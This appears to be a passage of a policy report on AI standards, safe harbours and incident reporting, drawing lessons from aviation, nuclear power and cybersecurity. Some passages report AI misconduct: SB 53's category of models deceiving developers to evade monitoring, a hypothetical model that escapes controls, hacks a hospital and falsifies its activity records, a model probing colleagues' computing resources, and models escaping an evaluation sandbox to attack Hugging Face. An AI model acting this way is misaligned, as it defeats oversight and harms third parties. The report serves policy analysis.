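If the EU eventually replaces the code with a harmonised standard, a committee like JTC 21 would take over the writing from appointed experts. Developers would have more legal certainty and probably more influence over the text.

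### What legal effect costs a standards body

A standards body loses some control over a standard that gains legal effect. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked after a builder used crushed stone containing pyrite beneath it. The builder's dispute with the supplier depended partly on whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law. It also ruled that the presumption of compliance didn't bind an Irish court deciding what the supplier owed the builder under their contract.

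Judges therefore make the final decision on what such a standard means, and a company that follows it can still lose a private lawsuit. The court also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies closely. The Commission says it has since strengthened its oversight. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, and its reviewers use a checklist to assess whether a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and has reproducible tests. This oversight makes it harder for companies to write themselves an easy standard, but it probably also slows the work.

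Standards bodies can also lose money when their standards gain legal effect. The national members of CEN and CENELEC sell copies of European standards. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law required the Commission to disclose them. The international bodies ISO and IEC, whose texts are often the basis for European standards, have since gone to court over the release of standards that contain their material. If they became less willing to share their texts, European committees would have to write more from scratch.

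The judgment covers finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas aren't yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November, she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

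### Who sits on the committees

The inquiry began when Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. In a January 2025 report, the group had counted 55% of the committee's members as working for companies or consultancies. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire organised by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness.

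The two figures may differ because a consultant can count as independent in one and as part of industry in the other. Outsiders can't check this, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

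It makes sense to have companies on these committees because they know how developers build AI systems and will have to use the standards. The Commission rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. But a standard on hiring software may have to specify how much discrimination testing is enough. That isn't purely a technical question, and the companies that would pay for the tests have an interest in the answer.

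Civil society groups can take part in standards work but have far fewer people to send. The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, which must cover everything from toys to machinery as well as AI. Most of the money goes to the small business and consumer groups, while the trade unions receive €366,000.

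This funding seems to support private effort. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, a trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the small business organisation leads the group responsible for the risk management standard. The environmental organisation appears mostly to follow the work without contributing to technical discussions. The Commission says the groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of participating.

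The emergency measures of October 2025 may have made this imbalance worse. Choosing drafters from experts who were already active favours organisations that could afford to send someone to years of meetings. If a small group waits until the public enquiry to comment, the first version may also gain legal effect before JTC 21 deals with its objection.

### Rewards for following a standard

American states have mostly preferred to reward organisations for following a framework. The best-known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage AI risks but sets no pass mark. NIST is a government body, though it consulted companies and other groups when writing the framework.

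Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations through testing or internal review and that followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The defence never took effect, because legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law starts in January 2027 and relies more on notices and human review than on risk management programmes.

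A similar defence has been in force in Texas since 1 January 2026. The state's AI law bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems before the Attorney General finds them. But the protection is worth little to a large developer, because the law mainly covers intentional misconduct and the maximum fine is $200,000 per violation.

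A broader safe harbour would be worth more, but it could weaken the incentive to do better than the standard. Suppose a company that follows a standard still has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $20 million in damages. Extra testing would cost $500,000 and halve that chance, saving an average of $1 million in damages, so it is worth doing. If following the standard shielded the company from all damages, the testing would save it nothing. If the shield covered a quarter of the damages, the testing would still save $750,000, and the company would still have reason to do it.

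Ohio has given companies a broader legal protection in cybersecurity since 2018. A company whose security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's, can use this as a defence when people sue it over a data breach. The defence could persuade a careless company to adopt a framework, but it might also make a careful one less willing to do more than the framework requires.

Whoever revises the framework can also change what a state law rewards. Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so a federal revision could change the conditions for the defence without a vote in Texas. Such a revision is realistic, since the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework.

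Colorado would have rewarded companies for following ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission decided that the same standard was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirements. It found that the two have fundamentally different purposes and define risk differently. The ISO standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company that voluntarily obtained ISO certification can probably reuse some of the work, but it can't rely on the certificate in Europe. Some companies may therefore decide not to renew it.

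### When Congress replaced the authors

Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), their professional body, wrote auditing standards, and accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Then the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after accounting frauds that their auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to stop.

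The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the writing of auditing standards for listed companies to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The federal securities regulator appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. Compulsory fees fund the board, so it doesn't depend on donations from the firms it oversees. It also inspects those firms and can punish them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board rely on standards proposed by the profession. In April 2003, the board decided to write its own, but it temporarily adopted the AICPA's existing standards, some of which were still in force 20 years later. Companies complained about the cost of the board's 2004 standard for auditing internal controls, and the board replaced it with a simpler one in 2007. The AICPA kept writing standards for audits of private companies.

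Research on what followed is fairly favourable. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and that they had generally done poorer work than those that stayed. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the board had begun inspecting their auditors, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. But Congress changed who wrote the standards at the same time as it introduced new inspections and penalties, and these studies are better evidence for inspections than for having a public body write the standards.

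The public board still had to hire people from the profession, which created other conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG used confidential information from former and current board employees to learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. A public body that writes AI standards would probably have to recruit from the developers it oversees, and its staff could expect to earn more by going back.

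The same act let a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, keep setting the accounting standards that govern what companies put in their financial reports. Congress replaced the donations the board had relied on with compulsory fees from listed companies. The board's full-time members must also cut ties with their former employers. Auditors, by contrast, had been writing the rules for their own work. The two cases suggest that private bodies can keep writing standards if they don't depend on the companies that must follow them.

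### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the old AICPA, because its members are the companies whose work it describes. Its papers cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders, so its members include most of the leading American developers.

None of the four main AI laws gives the Forum's papers legal effect, but the papers could still influence how the laws are applied. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety policies how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU's Code of Practice similarly refers to best practices that developers of the most capable models accept. The Forum can state what those developers agree on more credibly than most other bodies.

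These references give members a reason to write more guidance. A developer that follows a Forum paper can cite it when a regulator asks why it chose a particular test. The references could also make the guidance weaker, since regulators and courts could hold members to an ambitious paper they wrote. Members also have to agree, and if they do very different amounts of outside testing, they are unlikely to describe the largest amount as the industry's consensus. CSIS observes that industry prefers flexible frameworks that let each company make its own decisions, which would also favour general guidance over precise requirements.

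The Forum published several of its technical reports in 2025, while the EU was finishing its code and California was debating SB 53. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged this work, and so may the commitments many of the same companies had made in Seoul. The Forum's guidance and the laws cover similar topics partly because both drew on those commitments, so the overlap doesn't show that legislators copied the Forum.

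Companies also may not follow the Forum's guidance. Many of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues graded were vague on matters the Forum's papers had already covered, such as risk thresholds.

California's November 2026 proposal to have the state set baseline testing standards would reduce the Forum's influence if it became law. But the state would still need the technical knowledge of the Forum's members, who would have a strong reason to supply it, because a baseline that copied their existing methods would cost them the least to meet.

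## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Tests and standards can cover only known dangers, and much of that knowledge comes from accidents and near misses. People who make mistakes usually know the most about them, and they have the most to lose by reporting them. Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity all combine compulsory reporting with voluntary reporting. The two can support each other, but they conflict when an authority can punish people for what they report voluntarily.

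### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

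The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. The programme failed, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Most aviation organisations opposed it, partly because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near misses. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with the organisations' support.

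Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each one within five working days and may phone the reporter for more detail. The analysts remove identifying details, then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The analysts include retired controllers and active pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

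Reynard, who directed the reporting system for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of protection in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. "Use immunity" means the FAA can't use the report against anyone. "Transactional immunity" protects the reporter from a penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation in another way. For example, a pilot might accidentally climb above the assigned altitude and report it to NASA three days later. If a controller has already told the FAA, the FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but the pilot can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by showing the strip NASA returned as proof of the report.

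FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this second protection:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

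Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In both cases it includes the reporter's name and sends a copy to the FAA.

The original waiver was broader. A timely report from one person generally protected everyone involved in an incident, including those who had said nothing. In 1979, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, argued that this made enforcement too difficult and proposed ending the waiver. Pilots' groups objected, and the FAA settled for a narrower one. Reynard believes that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended all immunity under the system, and perhaps the system itself. He also thinks a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

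The system grew despite the narrower waiver. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023. By April 2026, it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million in total. Air traffic also grew during those 50 years, and airlines can now send copies of their internal reports electronically, so the increase doesn't prove that people became more willing to admit mistakes.

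### What report counts can and can't measure

The people who choose to report may differ from those who don't. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports that NASA received in February 2026, while mechanics sent 3%. Pilots may send more because there are more of them, they know the system better, or they worry more about losing their licences, so these shares don't measure how many mistakes each group made. The number of reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

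Reports are filtered further after they arrive, and fewer than 20% enter the public database, according to the FAA. The system's rules also forbid analysts from checking a story with other witnesses. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Research Council, 2009) concludes that voluntary reports can help explain unsafe events but can't provide statistically valid measures of safety.

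Incident counts can be misleading, as the FAA's figures on near misses show. After the government fired about three quarters of its air traffic controllers for going on strike in 1981, the FAA cited falling near-miss reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never entered the database. The FAA revised its counts from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, which showed that near misses had been rising all along.

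More near-miss reports didn't necessarily mean more danger. In 1985, when the FAA began logging every report as it arrived, it counted 777 near misses. There were only 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest number in 20 years. A regulator that rewarded companies for low report counts would mostly be rewarding them for not reporting incidents.

### Accidents that nobody may keep quiet about

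Compulsory reporting in aviation covers a much narrower set of events. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. The operator must also report certain incidents that could easily have been worse, such as a fire during flight or a landing on the wrong runway. It must file a written report on an accident within ten days and preserve the wreckage and records for investigators.

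Voluntary reporting to NASA doesn't replace any of these duties. The two systems complement each other because they collect different information from different people. A compulsory notice comes from the operator and starts an investigation into a serious event, while a voluntary report usually comes from an individual and may concern something that caused no damage, such as a confusing runway sign. Reynard argues that compulsory systems may collect more reports but tend to get superficial ones, because people just fill in the form and worry about how the authorities will use their answers. More than 70% of the reports to NASA in the voluntary system's first 19 years included an admission of human error.

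Mandatory and voluntary reporting can still overlap. In 2010, the NTSB began requiring reports of some alerts from collision-warning equipment in aircraft. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Declaration of Independence (Expanded Version)*, reports that some safety professionals thought the requirement was out of step with the industry's growing voluntary exchange of flight data. The NTSB expected its investigations to complement that exchange. The requirement didn't remove NASA's protections for people who report the same event. No study has established whether crews became less open after it took effect.

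### Public rules and private grades in nuclear power

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who didn't know about the earlier event, made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

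US power companies responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to inspect each nuclear plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also studies equipment failures and operator errors and sends the lessons to all its members.

INPO does not publish its grades or reports, but it reveals the grades to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly therefore has to face the heads of every other nuclear company. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

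The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, works mostly in public. Plants must notify it of serious events within hours and file a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports, and INPO's analysts also read them, so the voluntary system uses information collected by the compulsory one.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for copies of confidential reports that INPO had given the NRC. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and wouldn't normally release to the public, even if the NRC could have demanded it. The ruling protects candour, but it also means that people who live near a plant can't read what may be the frankest assessment of it.

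In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributes the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the board of the plant's owner a damning assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives left in 1988. INPO's private criticism had much more force after the owners had seen that the NRC could shut their plant.

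Rees's other explanation is that each company had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry. Federal law adds a financial reason. If an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country can be required to pay more than $150 million per reactor.

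Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules during the same period. Both organizations missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years of INPO and NRC visits.

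The nuclear companies also had unusually little to lose by helping one another. Most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, whereas AI developers compete directly. Nuclear plants also use similar equipment, so a lesson from one often applies to the others.

### Cybersecurity and the fear of being sued

A company that detects a cyberattack can help others by sharing technical details, such as the internet address the attack came from. It may hesitate because customers could sue over the release of their data, cooperating with competitors could raise antitrust questions, or a regulator could use the information against it.

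The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these obstacles. The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts the shared information from public-records requests, allows competitors to exchange it and limits how regulators can use it. It doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the poor security that let the attacker in.

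Legal protection hasn't been enough to keep organizations sharing information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The legal protections stayed the same during that period. A federal agency that had been a major contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns. The figure doesn't cover all sharing, since companies can still exchange information through other channels, including industry groups.

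The protections have since become less reliable. Congress let the 2015 act expire on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it until 30 September 2026. Anything shared after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the act again. These short renewals make it hard for a company's lawyers to recommend a long-term sharing agreement that relies on the act.

Congress added a reporting duty in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare to report a major cyber incident to the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed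 the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

The 2022 act includes some of the protections found in voluntary systems. A regulator can't base an enforcement action solely on a company's report, and nobody can sue a company merely for filing one. If a company doesn't report, the agency can issue a subpoena, and these protections don't cover the information the company then hands over. A company that expects the agency to find out about an incident therefore has a reason to report it first.

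### When a duty to report fails

Many companies might not expect regulators to find out about an incident they don't report. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, even though federal officials were already investigating an earlier one. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction in 2022.

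Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme modelled this problem in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016). A report to the authorities can help other companies protect themselves, but the company that files it bears most of the cost. A simplified version of the trade-off is that a company reports a breach it knows about if

a × S > C

where a is the chance that an audit uncovers an unreported breach, S is the fine and C is the cost of reporting. Without audits, or some other way for the regulator to find out, a is zero, and even an enormous fine has no effect.

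As a hypothetical example, suppose ten of 100 companies suffer a breach in a year, but only four of them notice. Reporting costs a company $300,000. If the regulator audits ten of the 100 companies at random, the probability of an audit, a, is 10%, so the four companies will report only if the fine exceeds $3 million.

The other six companies face the same fine, because in the model an audit can't tell whether a company concealed a breach or never knew about it. Each would pay an average of $300,000 for failing to report a breach it hadn't noticed. A regulator could excuse companies that didn't know, but it would have to prove what they knew, and companies would have less reason to look for breaches.

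The law can cost more than it saves even if every company that knows of a breach reports it. If each audit costs $50,000, the ten audits and four reports cost $1.7 million in total. The law then produces a net gain of $300,000 if each report saves other companies $500,000, but a net loss of $100,000 if each report saves them only $400,000. Laube and Böhme likewise conclude that it may be hard to find a level of sanctions at which such a law benefits society.

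The value of a report depends on what the recipient does with it. Laws that require companies to tell affected customers may be more effective because customers can act on the warning themselves, for instance by cancelling a bank card. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that such laws in US states reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

### China's 48-hour rule

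Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software, hardware or other network products to report security vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Companies often can't fix a vulnerability that quickly, so the government can learn how to break into a product while its users are still exposed.

The rule encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry but doesn't give them the same 48-hour duty. They may tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its own product, but they may not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation. They also generally may not publish those details before a fix is available.

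A case from the rule's first months suggested that this permission might be less useful in practice. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation behind it. Security researchers normally consider this responsible behaviour. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies could easily have concluded that they should tell the state first, or that helping a foreign vendor wasn't worth the trouble.

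It is much harder to show that Chinese researchers shared less. *Dragon Tails* (2022), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted how often vendors such as Microsoft and Apple publicly credited people in China for finding flaws. But a researcher who fears the authorities can ask a vendor to leave their name out, which would look like a decline in sharing. Earlier events also affected the count. China stopped its researchers from entering foreign hacking competitions in 2018, and the US put the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 under trade restrictions in 2020. A fall in credits after 2021 would be weak evidence that the rule reduced sharing, and steady credits wouldn't show that researchers were still reporting everything they found.

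There is better evidence about why they might hesitate. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the vulnerabilities it receives with other bodies, including one tied to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. It didn't publish evidence that any particular attack had used a flaw reported under the rule, so the link is an inference.

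The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report quickly, with a first warning due within 24 hours. But that duty, scheduled to begin in September 2026, covers only severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, so authorities receive far fewer secrets that an attacker could use.

### Design features that recur

The American systems differ in who reports and why, but they use similar methods to make reporting less risky.

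| System | Recipient | Confidentiality | Protection for those who report | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | A research agency that can't punish | NASA removes names and destroys the originals | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations | Safety alerts, a newsletter and a public database |
| INPO | An industry body | Grades and reports stay within the industry | No general immunity from the NRC | Plant visits and lessons from other plants |
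| 2015 cybersecurity act | Other companies and the government | Exempt from public-records requests | No lawsuits over permitted sharing; limits on regulators' use | Threat information from other participants |
| 2022 cybersecurity act, once in force | A government cybersecurity agency | Exempt from public-records requests | No lawsuits or enforcement based solely on the report | Anonymised findings published every quarter |

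Aviation provides the clearest evidence that a separate recipient helps a reporting programme win support. The FAA offered to waive penalties in 1975, but the industry supported the programme only after NASA took over the reports. NASA also offered stronger confidentiality, so the change of recipient may not fully explain the difference. In China, the recipient isn't separate from the state bodies that might exploit the information, and those who report have no comparable assurance about how the government will use it.

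**Confidentiality.** NASA's method protects people well because the agency removes their names from the reports and so can't leak them later. But nobody can use the reports to check whether a particular airline keeps making the same mistake. INPO knows which plant each report concerns and can follow up, but the public has to trust it to do so. Compulsory reports can fill part of this gap if the regulator publishes them, as the NRC does.

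The FAA found decades ago that fear of punishment kept pilots from reporting near misses. NASA's voluntary reporting system offers limited immunity. It excludes crimes and accidents and gives repeat offenders less protection, so that people can't escape the consequences of reckless behaviour by reporting it. The limits also keep the voluntary system from undermining the compulsory one, since an airline can't avoid an accident investigation by reporting to NASA.

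NASA sends each reporter an acknowledgement and passes urgent warnings to whoever can fix the problem. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Reynard argues that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. Companies that share information about cyber threats would probably stop too if they received little useful information in return.

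These features matter less for events that nobody can hide. A regulator will hear about a plane crash even if the airline says nothing, so a compulsory report mainly speeds up the investigation. But a stolen database or an unpublished vulnerability may stay secret for years. A duty to report those only works if the regulator has audits, whistleblowers or another independent source of information, and the staff to turn reports into warnings that others can use.

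## AI incident reporting under the new laws

California's duty to report AI incidents took effect in January 2026, but it did not cover that year's best-known incident. The state laws mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice also covers cyberattacks that injure nobody, though only for companies that have signed it.

### What developers must report

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

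- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce it. The second category covers only disasters, because the act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk.

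Illinois uses much the same four categories, according to National Law Review. New York originally planned to go further with a 2025 bill that required reports of potential serious harm before an incident happened, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Since the March 2026 amendment, New York's list of incidents has largely followed California's.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
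|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Yearly summary by January 2029 |
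| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular summary; officials must protect trade secrets |

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. A company that reasonably believes on Monday that an incident occurred, but confirms it three weeks later, could still be on time in California but would be well over two weeks late in Illinois.

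The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, but the code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its weights. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final one within 60 days.

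### One incident under four laws

Suppose a developer covered by all four laws is using its newest model for ordinary coding work. The model escapes the company's controls and breaks into a hospital's computer system. The developer discovers this at noon on 1 March 2027. The table gives the deadline for a first report, depending on what else happened.

| What happened | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
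|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was hurt and the model deceived nobody | No report | No report | 6 March |
| Nobody was hurt, but the model falsified its activity records in a way that shows higher catastrophic risk | 16 March | 4 March | 6 March |
| A patient was seriously injured because doctors couldn't see their records | 16 March | 4 March | 6 March |

If the model is still inside the system and patients are in immediate danger, the developer has until noon on 2 March to alert a suitable authority in California or Illinois. Once it has written a report for Illinois, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California, so the shorter deadlines may also speed up reports to California.

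In the first row, only European officials would hear about a model that had broken into a hospital. The hospital itself might not hear, because these laws require reports to authorities but not warnings to victims. Other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, might require a warning.

### Voluntary channels

Companies can share warnings about AI before anyone is harmed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

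An escape in which nobody was hurt could fall under the agreement, because it might reveal a flaw in a testing environment that other developers also use. But the institute found that the details of how members use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders can't tell how often they exchange warnings. The agreement also serves the Forum's members, and neither the hospital in the example nor Hugging Face is a member.

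The AI Incident Database, by contrast, is open to the public. It had indexed more than 1,300 incidents by mid-2026, but it relies on press reports, so it misses escapes that companies keep quiet about.

Developers know about those events, and some publish them. In a July 2026 report on a model that had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI described replaying some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other computing resources without a good reason and tried but failed to get into those of other employees. None of the state laws would require a developer to report this. Another developer could learn from OpenAI's account, but OpenAI chose which cases to describe and judged their severity itself.

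Companies had also made promises to governments before SB 53. The institute's July 2025 edition, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), records that Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. This notice would warn officials about a dangerous ability before anyone misused it, whereas SB 53's incident reports come afterwards.

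### Antitrust, liability and trade secrets

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about a security flaw seldom does that, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Companies run a greater antitrust risk if they also agree on how to respond, for example by all delaying their next models. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Depending on its terms, such a pact could raise antitrust questions that exchanging warnings wouldn't.

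Congress can exempt companies that share AI incident information with each other from federal antitrust law, as it did for cyber threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A state can generally shield companies from that law only by clearly adopting the restriction on competition as state policy and actively supervising it. Requiring companies to report incidents to a state agency avoids most of this difficulty because competitors don't have to agree on anything.

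Liability is harder to remove. California's suit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information, so publishing less carries legal risks too.

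A statute could forbid anyone to use an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while letting victims sue over the incident itself. NASA's reporting system gives pilots a similar protection. SB 53's reporting section has no such protection. If California added one, it wouldn't necessarily bind federal courts or other countries, and it wouldn't shield a developer from customers' anger.

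Trade secrets are easier to protect in reports to the state than in reports to competitors. The section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public-records requests and keeps trade secrets out of the yearly summaries. Officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another public body. A statute can also provide that a company keeps legal protection for a secret it reports. Competitors would still know any secret shared with them, so a developer may hesitate to tell them exactly how its model escaped if this would reveal how it trains or tests its models.

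### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the July 2026 intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking ability, for which it had turned off some safeguards.

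OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In July, it named a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable unreleased one. Its longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

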